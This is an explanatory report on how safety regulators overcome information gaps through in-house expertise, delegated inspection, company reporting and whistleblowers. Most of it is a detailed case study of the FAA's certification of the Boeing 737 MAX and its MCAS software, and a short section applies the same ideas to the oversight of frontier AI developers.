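# Regulator expertise, delegated inspection and whistleblower reports in the oversight of safety-critical industries and AI developers

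## How does a safety regulator know whether a company is safe?

A safety regulator is a government agency that sets minimum standards for products or activities that can kill people, and checks whether companies meet them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, and other agencies regulate nuclear reactors, cars, medicines, medical devices and offshore drilling. These agencies rarely build or operate anything themselves. The company that makes a product holds most of the test results, drawings, fault records and staff complaints that would show whether the product is safe, and it may have commercial reasons to withhold some of them.

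Economists call this gap an information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows something that matters to the other and need not share it. Regulators have four main ways to narrow it. They employ their own experts. They let company employees carry out some official checks on their behalf, which is called delegated inspection. They collect reports from companies, and they hear from whistleblowers, insiders who take a concern to a regulator, a legislature or the public.

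### Why the company knows more

*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) describes how companies learn about their products' risks in the ordinary course of business, since they run tests, read complaints from customers and workers, and own the production line. Tobacco companies knew about the dangers of cigarettes, and chemical companies about the health risks of vinyl chloride emissions, decades before the government did. Companies usually have an even larger advantage in knowing what to do about a risk, because they have a better idea of how they could change the design, what that would cost and how long it would take.

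Companies can also benefit from withholding information from a regulator. Coglianese and colleagues model this as a game between two companies that know the same unwelcome fact about their industry. Each would rather disclose it if the other is going to, but both do best if neither does, so both keep quiet. This breaks down when the fact would hurt one company less than the other. A company that can fix a hazard cheaply may want the regulator to know about it, because the resulting rule will cost its competitors more. Coglianese and colleagues advise regulators to look for such a company before compelling disclosure, unless the matter is urgent. A company under subpoena tends to hand over only what the agency asked for. The advice helps less when the hazard lies in one company's own product, because competitors may not know about it.

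Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a recent case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A developer's safety claims rest mostly on its own tests because it alone has full access to its models, and it runs those tests while competing to release sooner. Outsiders can try the public product, but they can't learn from it under what conditions the company ran its evaluations, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about training data and about safety problems that developers find during development. A regulator may not even know that a model exists if the developer uses it only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out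 that the agency needs jurisdiction to demand the same facts it needs to establish jurisdiction. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then addressed, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers start hosting outside evaluators inside the company now. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

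### Three approvals for one airliner

In aviation, for example, the regulator's approval system relies on facts that the company supplies. An airliner needs three separate approvals. To illustrate them, suppose a manufacturer designs a new airliner whose cargo door closes with eight latches.

The type certificate is the FAA's approval of the design. For the door, the FAA has to decide whether eight latches of this strength are enough. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes how the work is divided. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that the design meets each rule, supplies the engineering data and safety assessments, and conducts the ground and flight tests. The FAA decides which rules apply, judges whether the proposed tests are sound, inspects prototypes and oversees the flight tests. The FAA therefore makes its own judgment, but bases it mostly on evidence from the manufacturer.

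A production certificate permits a company to build copies of the approved design. The FAA audits the company's quality system to check whether workers fit all eight latches every time, and whether the company catches the mistake when they fit only seven.

Finally, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. The federal regulation *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, published online in the eCFR, requires the individual aircraft to conform to the approved design, so an airliner designed with eight latches must have all eight. The aircraft must also be in a condition for safe operation.

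According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a company with a production certificate can obtain the airworthiness certificate for each aircraft "without further showing". A company that has only the type certificate must offer every aircraft to the FAA for inspection, and the FAA normally stops these inspections after six months because its resources are limited. In routine production, the FAA therefore relies heavily on its review of the company's own inspection system.

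### The four channels

The regulator's own experts are the channel that depends least on the company, but their knowledge tends to be general. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of an agency that understands how air pollutants affect health but knows much less about what happens in a particular plant. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to show that manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes, its laboratory tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and found nothing useful. The better evidence came from inside the industry. Nobody on the team writing the FDA's tobacco rule had been inside a cigarette factory until the head of Philip Morris agreed to a tour. Experts are still worth having, partly because the other channels work badly without them. For example, an agency can't demand a document that it doesn't know should exist.

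Under delegated inspection, a regulator relies on the company's own experts. *Boeing 737 Max* (Stubblefield, 2026), a University of Michigan case study, describes an "expertise gap" that opens when an industry innovates faster than its regulator can learn, and that tends to move oversight into the industry itself. The FAA's main scheme is the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a company runs a unit of its own staff to make findings for the agency. The US Department of Agriculture has similarly handed parts of hog inspection to slaughterhouse employees.

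Company reports begin inside the company, and in aviation they increasingly come out of a safety management system (SMS). This is a company's formal process for finding hazards, judging their risk and checking that the fixes work. The US rule, in the eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, requires four components:

- a safety policy, which among other things makes one executive with control over money and staff accountable for safety
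- safety risk management, in which the company identifies hazards and chooses controls for them
- safety assurance, in which it monitors whether the controls work
- safety promotion, meaning training and communication

For the cargo door, the company would list a door opening in flight as a hazard, estimate how likely and how severe it is, add a control such as a second inspection of the latches, and later audit whether anyone does that inspection. The company itself defines the process for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Airlines already have to run such a system, and manufacturers that held both a type and a production certificate for the same product in May 2024 have until May 28, 2027 to do the same.

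The rule also requires a confidential system through which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal. Reporting through this system differs from whistleblowing. In the door example, suppose a mechanic finds an aircraft with seven latches. If she tells her supervisor or enters the fault in the company's system, she has made an internal safety report. If the company then tells the FAA, that is self-disclosure. If she goes to the FAA herself, or to a member of Congress or a newspaper, that is a whistleblower report, which people usually make after an internal report has achieved nothing. The three differ in who decides whether the regulator hears of the fault. Manufacturers must also send the FAA a summary of their employees' confidential reports every six months, which gives the agency some view of internal reporting, but the company writes the summary.

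Some self-disclosure is compulsory. The holder of a type certificate must report certain failures and defects, including fires caused by a system fault and engine failures, within 24 hours. That period begins only when the company determines that such a failure occurred, so a company that takes longer to decide can report later. Companies disclose other information in exchange for leniency. The US Environmental Protection Agency once waived penalties for companies that came forward with studies of toxic substances they should already have submitted. According to Coglianese and colleagues, companies submitted 11,000 studies. Some companies said that the old rules had been unclear and that they had hidden nothing, which may be true of many. Either way, the agency had been regulating without these studies.

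Whistleblowers also matter because of that number. An agency can spot a missing reply much more easily than a reply that leaves something out. When Eli Lilly applied to sell its drug Oraflex in the United States, it failed to disclose deaths overseas, and the drug reportedly caused about fifty American deaths before the company withdrew it. Someone who has seen the omitted information can tell the regulator that it exists. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration excuses employers with strong safety records from routine inspections but still reviews complaints from their workers.

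### When delegation is risky

Delegated inspection gives the company the most responsibility of the four. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* argues that delegation is more likely to go wrong when the company has an incentive to withhold information, when the agency struggles to monitor the work because the technology is complex and the agency's resources are thin, and when the company has influence over the agency. It was published while Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded after two crashes that killed 346 people.

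Companies have the strongest incentive to withhold information when other people suffer the harm. Brookings argues that the prospect of paying for its own shortcuts did not seem to deter Boeing, which was under pressure from Airbus and Wall Street. Some analysts had thought aircraft manufacturers fairly immune to this incentive, because a crash tends to come soon after the mistake and investigators usually establish the cause. The deterrent should be even weaker in environmental regulation, because damage may take decades to appear.

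Engineers who understand the newest systems can earn more at the companies than at the agency. A larger budget would close some of that gap and help the agency monitor the companies, but it would do less to reduce the industry's influence over the agency. A large manufacturer has allies in Congress, and a senior official who came from the industry, or may one day work for it, has career reasons to stay on good terms with it.

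Brookings bases these conditions largely on one disaster, along with earlier research, and does not try to measure how much each condition contributes, so they are better used as warning signs than as a test. Aviation regulators in other countries also delegate, and delegation gives an agency access to expertise it could not otherwise afford, so delegation alone is not a reason for suspicion.

### Capture and its look-alikes

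People often explain failures of oversight by regulatory capture, in which the regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees. Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that observers diagnose capture far too quickly. They say a claim of capture needs three things: an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and evidence that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. A decision that happens to suit a company does not by itself show capture. They also distinguish degrees of capture, calling it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing the agency.

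They accept that so high a bar will miss some real cases, and not everyone would set it so high. The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016) describes a panel at which the law professor Sidney Shapiro argued that an agency which frequently adopts rules favoring the companies it regulates "raises at least an inference of capture". A similar pattern in safety approvals seems a fair reason to investigate, but it can't prove capture, because two other failures produce the same pattern.

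Suppose the FAA approves a cargo door whose latches turn out to be too weak. If the manufacturer never sent in the test in which a latch broke, the FAA lacked information, and the remedy is better access through wider reporting duties, penalties for omissions, and protection for the employee who knows about the test. If the manufacturer did send it, but the FAA engineer had never worked on doors and missed what it meant, the agency lacked skill and needs to hire, train or borrow people who would have understood. If the engineer understood the test and objected, but a manager overruled the objection to keep the manufacturer happy, that begins to look like capture. More data or more engineers would not have helped in that case, because the agency already had what it needed to refuse approval.

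The three can be very hard to tell apart from outside. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty, 2017) presents a mathematical model of an agency that can learn about its field only by watching how a company regulates itself. In the model, the more complex the field is, the more the outcome favors the company, because the agency depends on the company's knowledge. If the agency's aims differ from the company's, the company also puts less effort into regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it.

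The remedies can also work against each other. Keeping officials strictly separate from industry protects against capture, but it cuts off the informal conversations through which they learn a great deal. Coglianese and colleagues argue that some closeness to individual companies, which others might call capture, can serve the public if the agency gets information in return. Hiring engineers from the industry brings in skill, but these engineers then oversee their former colleagues and perhaps their next employers.

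## Would a more expert regulator have caught the fault in the 737 MAX?

The Boeing 737 MAX is a good case for distinguishing between missing information, missing skill and capture, because so many investigators have examined its approval. The FAA approved the first version in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was faulty.

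A more expert FAA would probably have objected to that design if its experts had seen a full description of it. Most of the FAA's experts never saw one, partly because Boeing left things out and partly because the FAA had handed much of the review to Boeing's own staff. Better engineers would have helped, but they probably wouldn't have been enough on their own to catch the fault.

### What the software did

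The MAX is an update of an airliner that the FAA first approved in 1967. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and placed them differently, which changed how it handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail. Pilots normally use the stabilizer for trim, which means balancing the aircraft so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. When the nose rose too far relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer to lower the nose, without any command from the pilots.

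A wing stalls if its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too steep. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on only one and did not check it against the other. MCAS would therefore push the nose down even if the steep angle was a false reading. The pilots could trim the nose back up, but MCAS then reset and pushed it down again if the sensor was still wrong. In its later review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and these repeated commands as its first two safety issues.

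Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with a false activation of MCAS. The reasoning appears in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognize a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in those four seconds the stabilizer would move 1.08 degrees, which a pilot should be able to overcome.

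The panel found no study that supported the four-second response time. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even when the pilots expected the event. A test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight knows neither. The calculation also covers only one activation.

### The two crashes

The day before the first crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat worked out what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They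 landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

On October 29, 2018, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings just after takeoff. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

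Both crews failed to follow Boeing's recovery procedure, as Insurance Journal reported. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight did recover, but they had a third pilot who was free to think about the problem. Boeing had also told pilots almost nothing about MCAS before the first crash.

### What the FAA knew, and when

Boeing mentioned MCAS to FAA officials at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but concentrated on the engines and other differences from the previous model, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of the 737's existing speed trim system. This was at least partly deliberate. The House Transportation Committee cites an internal email from June 2013 about a plan to describe MCAS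 as part of speed trim, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training. One of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA agreed with the plan.

At that stage MCAS was a fairly mild system. Boeing had designed it for high-speed maneuvers, in which the MAX might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling requirements. Boeing indicated that it would not activate often, and the FAA did not review it in detail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA initially kept responsibility for approving MCAS-related safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing's unit.

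Then, during flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, which meant that a system designed for unusual maneuvers could now activate in ordinary flight. In 2016, the company let MCAS move the stabilizer further to push the nose down, because the air exerts less force on the tail at low speed.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general, its internal watchdog, later reconstructed who knew about this change. Boeing did not send the FAA documents detailing it (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, 2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it anyway. The certification engineers and the officials who approve the level of pilot training told the inspector general that they did not know, as Courthouse News reported. Boeing also mentioned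 the change in briefings to various FAA staff, but Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that it minimized the significance. Information about MCAS was also dropped from the draft of the pilots' operating manual, so the FAA board that assesses training needs did not fully understand the system either.

The FAA began asking detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, more than two months after the first crash. A draft report by its staff concluded that Boeing's safety assessment did not contain enough information for an independent reviewer to fully understand how MCAS worked. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed, and they never finished it because they considered it "overtaken by events".

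### Missing information

That abandoned draft is some of the best evidence that the FAA lacked information. By then FAA engineers knew which system to look at, but they still found Boeing's account unclear and incomplete. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general similarly concluded that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

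The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains how the FAA could have overlooked MCAS even though it was in Boeing's paperwork. Many of the documents Boeing submitted were revisions of documents for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The documents would not have told the FAA's technical staff which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing never updated the certification plans to cover the low-speed version. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, which left out important assumptions and came too late to influence the design.

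The House Transportation Committee, in a report written by Democratic staff, goes further and accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment". Its most serious example is a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to a false MCAS activation, a result the pilot judged "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed a four-second response, and in ten seconds the stabilizer could move more than twice as far. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about the test. The committee calls this inexcusable but concedes that no rule required Boeing to tell them, and it argues for a duty to disclose such results.

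Boeing also kept delivering aircraft with a safety alert it knew did not work. The alert was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed.

Boeing's omissions only partly explain why the FAA knew so little. The agency relied on Boeing to identify significant changes from earlier models, and it did not focus on MCAS because Boeing did not list it among them. The FAA also chose to give up the safety documents. The Department of Transportation OIG found that both Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which suggests that another company could have followed it and left the FAA equally uninformed.

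### Missing skill

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about two dozen engineers for some 1,500 unit members. During the MAX certification it had no dedicated specialist in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, and relied on pilots and flight-test engineers instead. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), also by Democratic staff, takes this from the inspector general. It adds testimony from FAA engineer Mike Dostert, who wrote that the office had only two flight-controls specialists for all of Boeing's programs. He said both had very limited experience and neither had worked on flight controls or been trained in the 737's systems.

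Dostert contrasts this with the FAA's Seattle certification office, which oversaw Boeing until 2009 and had many flight-controls specialists, some of them senior. He believes FAA managers set up the new office to keep those engineers out of the way. A 2010 FAA presentation instead gives its purpose as more focus on delegation and more standardization. The Joint Authorities Technical Review partly supports Dostert on staffing. It found two technical staff assigned to each Boeing program, some of them new engineers with limited airworthiness experience, but could not establish how experienced the office's engineers were overall.

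A human factors specialist might well have challenged the four-second assumption. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to the FAA's main human factors rule, and nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with MCAS. However, the four-second assumption came from the FAA's guidance, so the specialist would have had to challenge the agency as well as Boeing.

A good safety engineer might have questioned the arithmetic in Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing classed a certain MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no higher than one in ten million, or 10⁻⁷. To show this, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by the probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and maneuvers, which it put at one in a thousand. The failure itself could then be as likely as one in ten thousand:

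10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on flight testing. The panel believed it was meant to help choose which conditions to test, and that using it in this kind of safety calculation was not standard industry practice.

Boeing also had to show that pilots could handle an aircraft that was badly out of trim. It tested three seconds of stabilizer movement at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees. At the MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees per second, three seconds would have produced 0.81 degrees. A reviewer could have caught the difference with simple arithmetic, but only if they knew that MCAS could move the stabilizer by mistake and how fast it would move it.

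Skill alone could have helped the FAA only to a limited extent. The FAA's skilled test pilots knew about the 2016 change, but the certification engineers did not. Boeing employed far more experts than the FAA, and it put MCAS into service even though some of its own engineers had raised concerns internally.

Skill and information are hard to separate, because experts are better at noticing what a company has left out. The panel believed FAA technical staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a formal paper on it, because Boeing was using the stabilizer in a new way, to change how the control column felt. It thought such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the column.

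### Would six to eight engineers have seen it?

Joe Jacobsen, an FAA engineer who retired in 2021, is more confident, and in his account the FAA had the skill to catch the flaw but failed to use it. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that, by his estimate, six to eight of the agency's experienced engineers would have identified it if they had been briefed on the design.

Several facts support him. He had worked at Boeing as an aerodynamicist for 11 years before joining the FAA, so he knew the kind of work he was judging. The flaw was also fairly obvious, because angle-of-attack sensors had a long history of failing and engineers generally avoid letting one unreliable part control something critical. Boeing's own 787 checks angle-of-attack data for errors before other systems use it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably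 have led to a safer design.

But Jacobsen and the panel both gave their views after two crashes had shown where to look, and Jacobsen's estimate is not based on a test. A fair test would have given Boeing's 2016 documents to engineers who had never heard of MCAS. The FAA's abandoned draft suggests that many of them would have struggled to understand the documents. Jacobsen's claim also assumes a proper briefing, which the FAA never got. By his own account, FAA officials still disagreed after the grounding, when they met to discuss an internal report that defended the original certification.

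His estimate therefore makes it plausible that a well-informed group of experienced engineers would have spotted the reliance on a single sensor. It doesn't show how likely they were to get the information, or whether managers would have backed them.

### Experts overruled

FAA managers did not always back their experts. When the agency was certifying Boeing's 787 long-haul airliner, an FAA technical specialist warned that the lithium-ion battery could cause a "catastrophic failure due to uncontrolled fire" and proposed a steel enclosure that would vent outside the aircraft. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the Senate Commerce Committee that managers overruled the specialist and delegated certification of the battery installation to Boeing, whose unit found the design compliant.

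Batteries on two 787s then failed, releasing heat, smoke and flammable electrolyte, and the FAA grounded the 787 in 2013. Before the aircraft could fly again, the FAA required changes that included a steel box around the battery, vented outside the plane.

This is stronger evidence than Jacobsen's estimate in one respect, because the specialist made the proposal before the fires. Collins, a critic of FAA management, is the source for who overruled whom. His account and that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, could both be true, but the Board put more weight on communication. It found that Boeing's unit members and the FAA's engineers had failed to communicate key assumptions and risks about batteries overheating, and that Boeing's safety assessments had missed weaknesses in the design.

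Collins said that managers overrode concerns from at least 13 FAA engineers, a pilot and four other managers about how the agency was judging the MAX's rudder controls. He also said that the FAA approved a fuel-pump design for the plane against an engineer's recommendation, although it made Airbus modify a comparable installation. Neither system was implicated in the crashes.

Nobody asked the senior engineers about MCAS. Jacobsen says this continued after the Lion Air crash. According to him, the FAA left supervision of the fix to a few engineers in the Boeing oversight office, and the unit members who had approved the original design evaluated the new one. If he is right, this is the clearest case of bypassed expertise, because the FAA knew about MCAS by then. A separate investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by Roger Wicker, found that Boeing had "inappropriately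 influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA was running those tests to decide whether the MAX could fly again.

The House Transportation Committee blames regulatory capture. That explanation fits the 787 battery and the cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists fairly well, if the whistleblowers' accounts are accurate. It fits the original approval of MCAS less well, because FAA officials could hardly have approved a flaw to please Boeing if they didn't know about it. Boeing's influence may, however, have contributed to the decision to delegate so much.

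A survey of the FAA's own staff suggests that the whistleblowers were not isolated. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, surveyed employees of the FAA's aviation safety organization in late 2019 and held focus groups in early 2020. The FAA published the results that August:

- 49% of those who responded believed that safety concerns or incidents would not be addressed
- 43% believed that the FAA delegated too many certification activities to industry
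- 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report safety issues

One employee said that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want".

These are large shares for a safety agency, but they measure what staff believed, not how often managers overruled anyone. Unhappy employees may be more likely to answer such a survey, and this one took place while the MAX was grounded and the FAA was under heavy criticism. The 34% figure covers people who thought fear kept employees in general from reporting, whether or not they were afraid themselves.

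### The rule that narrowed the review

A larger and more assertive office would still have had to follow the Changed Product Rule, which governs how the FAA approves changes to an existing design. According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026), the change and any area it affects must normally meet the latest safety standards. Exceptions include changes that are not "significant" and cases where meeting the latest standard would be impractical or add little to safety. A manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again.

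The FAA gave the MAX an amended type certificate, and its staff had no doubt that the plane qualified for one. The agency's guidance on what requires a new certificate focuses on large structural changes. Under that guidance, new software or a new role for the pilots is not a reason to require one.

MCAS was new, so the rule did not exempt it from review. But the angle-ofattack sensors it depended on were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did nothing to them, so they counted as neither changed nor affected, even though a bad reading could now move the stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that reviewers also examine areas "affecting a change", which would have included the sensors. A sharp engineer could have made the connection without such a rule, but nothing in the process prompted anyone to look for it.

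The exceptions also let Boeing keep an older system of cockpit alerts. Dostert told the Senate Commerce Committee that meeting the modern standards for alerts and crew interfaces would have prevented both accidents. His claim seems too strong. Better alerts might have helped the pilots understand what was wrong, but MCAS would still have relied on one sensor.

In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations, the first of which was to update the Changed Product Rule. The FAA agreed to all 14 but warned that it would have to harmonize its rules with those of foreign regulators, and its target date for many of them was almost five years away, as Gates reported. That date has passed, and the inspector general's office lists the recommendation on the Changed Product Rule as open.

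The FAA has mostly been collecting advice. An international working group made recommendations in 2022, and in 2024 the FAA set up the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which delivered 14 more that December. The agency then asked for clearer definitions. The committee replied on July 8, 2026, with its *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report*, which proposes, among much else, a standard method for identifying which parts of an aircraft a change affects. The committee can only advise, and the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists no proposed rule from that July to mid-September that would amend the Changed Product Rule.

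## What happens when company employees inspect on the regulator's behalf?

Delegated inspection lets the FAA use far more engineers than it employs, but those engineers have to judge the work of the company that pays them. FAA investigators, an expert panel and the Department of Transportation's inspector general have all reported evidence of undue pressure on Boeing's unit members, though none of them measured how often the pressure changed a finding.

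The FAA once limited this conflict of interest by choosing the engineers itself and supervising each of them. Under the ODA, it handed most of the selection and supervision to the companies, and in 2020 Congress told it to take some of that work back.

### From individual designees to company units

Congress has let aviation regulators delegate since the 1920s, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a 2024 report on Boeing. Before the ODA, the FAA mainly delegated to individuals. The Senate Commerce Committee describes one such group, designated engineering representatives, who were industry specialists that made findings about designs. The FAA usually appointed them for a year at a time and gave each an advisor, an FAA engineer with similar expertise who monitored their findings. Designees had no right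 to renewal, so the FAA could let an appointment lapse if the advisor was unhappy with the work.

The FAA also ran narrower schemes for whole organizations, covering small aircraft, major alterations and major repairs. In 1993 it asked an industry advisory group to consolidate and broaden them. The FAA proposed the resulting program, the ODA, in January 2004 and issued the final rule in October 2005. Boeing's unit dates from 2009.

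Under the ODA, the FAA authorized the company, and the company selected and managed the unit members. The FAA would check the company's procedures, self-audits and records "rather than concentrating on monitoring and supervising individual designees". The union representing FAA engineers objected that the agency's technical oversight would become less specific, which would eventually make flying less safe. The FAA replied that the change would free its staff for tasks that mattered more to safety. In 2011, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that companies could now appoint unit members with inadequate qualifications or a history of poor work.

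The FAA nevertheless set out to delegate more. An advisory committee report in 2012 recommended that "unless valid reasons exist to withhold complete delegation, a project should be delegated". From 2016, the FAA and industry kept a scorecard for the scheme. One of its goals was for the FAA to find a smaller share of the detected rule violations each year, and companies a larger one. The FAA's share would fall if companies got better at catching their own mistakes, or if the FAA stopped looking for them.

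### One finding, step by step

Take the cargo door with eight latches again, and suppose the FAA has delegated the question of whether the latches are strong enough.

A design engineer at the company tests the latches and writes a report arguing that they meet the rule. A unit member reads the report and decides whether the latches comply. While making that decision, she represents the FAA and is legally distinct from her employer. Her FAA duties can be a small part of her job, so she may spend the rest of the day on ordinary company work.

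A company still pays its employees while they inspect on the regulator's behalf. In 2021, Boeing separated the administration of the unit that does this work for the FAA from its design engineers and business units, which should have made the unit more independent. But three years later, an FAA panel found that some engineering unit members had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Company supervisors with authority over unit members' pay and careers also took part in the annual audits of those members' work for the FAA.

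The FAA may never see the test report. It approves the plan for showing that the design meets the rules and decides which findings to keep for itself. If it has delegated the finding on the latches, an FAA engineer might look at it during an audit or after something goes wrong. The unit member could call the FAA if she was worried, but FAA engineer Mike Dostert told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing required its unit members to get permission first.

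The FAA has wide legal discretion over how much it reviews. In 1984, the Supreme Court held that the agency was not liable for approving a Boeing 707 design that broke the rules, because the agency could decide for itself how much to check. The FAA has since cited that discretion to support delegating more. The committee objects that the case was about who pays damages, and that the FAA still has a statutory duty to find that a design meets the standards.

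### Sixty unit members for every FAA engineer

In February 2021, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's unit had 25 engineers and technical project managers, and the unit had about 1,500 members:

1,500 ÷ 25 = 60 unit members for each FAA employee

If an FAA engineer works 2,000 hours a year and spends all of them checking unit members' work, each member gets about 33 hours a year, less than one working week.

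The share of findings the FAA could review depends on how long reviewing them takes. Suppose a unit member spends half her time, or 1,000 hours a year, making findings for the FAA, and checking a finding takes a quarter as long as making it. Checking all her findings would then take 250 hours a year. With 33 hours available to check her work, the FAA could review about 13% of it. The office also had to make the findings the FAA had kept for itself. If that took half its time, the share would fall to about 7%.

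These hours are assumptions, but more generous ones don't change the result much. Even if the office had no other duties, it could check half of all findings only if a check took one-fifteenth as long as the original work.

The ratio probably overstates the problem for design work, because Boeing's unit includes factory inspectors and administrators as well as engineers, and the FAA has other staff who inspect factories. The office had also grown to 31 engineers and project managers by October 2021, which brought the ratio down to about 48 to one. Still, the inspector general interviewed 24 of the office's managers and staff, and 15 of them were concerned about staffing.

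An office that can review only a small share of findings has to choose the right ones, and it relies on the company's documents to do so. This is how the FAA missed the problems with MCAS. Former FAA engineer Michael Collins said that FAA managers pushed to delegate 95% of the certification work on the 787.

Collins also points out that the FAA certified the 757, 767, 777 and 747-400 with fewer engineers, who supervised the company's designees directly. If he is right, the number of engineers matters less than whether they know and talk to the people making the findings. But newer aircraft rely more on complex automation, so the old system might not have worked as well for them.

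### The case for delegation

The staffing ratio is also the best argument for delegation. If 1,500 unit members each spend half their time on FAA work, they do the work of 750 full-time employees. To replace them, the FAA would have to hire 30 times as many engineers and project managers as that office had in early 2021. It would have to compete for them with manufacturers that already struggle to find enough engineers.

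Company engineers also know things that an outsider would take months to learn. A unit member can ask the designer why a latch has a certain shape, watch it being tested and hear about a late change over lunch. An FAA engineer who visits occasionally would miss much of this.

Supporters of delegation can also point to aviation's safety record. According to the FAA, US commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. In 2017, airlines worldwide carried 4.1 billion passengers on scheduled services, with about 50 deaths, or 12.2 per billion passengers. A system that relied heavily on company employees throughout those years must have worked to some degree.

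The record is weaker evidence for the ODA in particular. Pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers also helped bring deaths down, and Boeing worked under the older system of individual designees for about half of those 20 years. The Senate Commerce Committee notes that the FAA certified two airliners under its systems approach, the 787 and the 737 MAX, and later grounded both. Two aircraft are too few to prove that the ODA made flying less safe, but they count against the claim that it made flying safer.

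### What the 2020 law changed

Congress kept delegation after the MAX crashes but gave the FAA more control over it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020, brings back two features of the old system by requiring the FAA to approve individual unit members and assign them safety advisors from its own staff.

| | Individual designee | Unit member before the law | Unit member under the law |
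|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the person? | The FAA | The company | The company, with FAA approval |
| Whom does the FAA supervise? | The individual | Mainly the company's system | The system, and individuals through safety advisors |
| Who pays? | Usually the manufacturer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |

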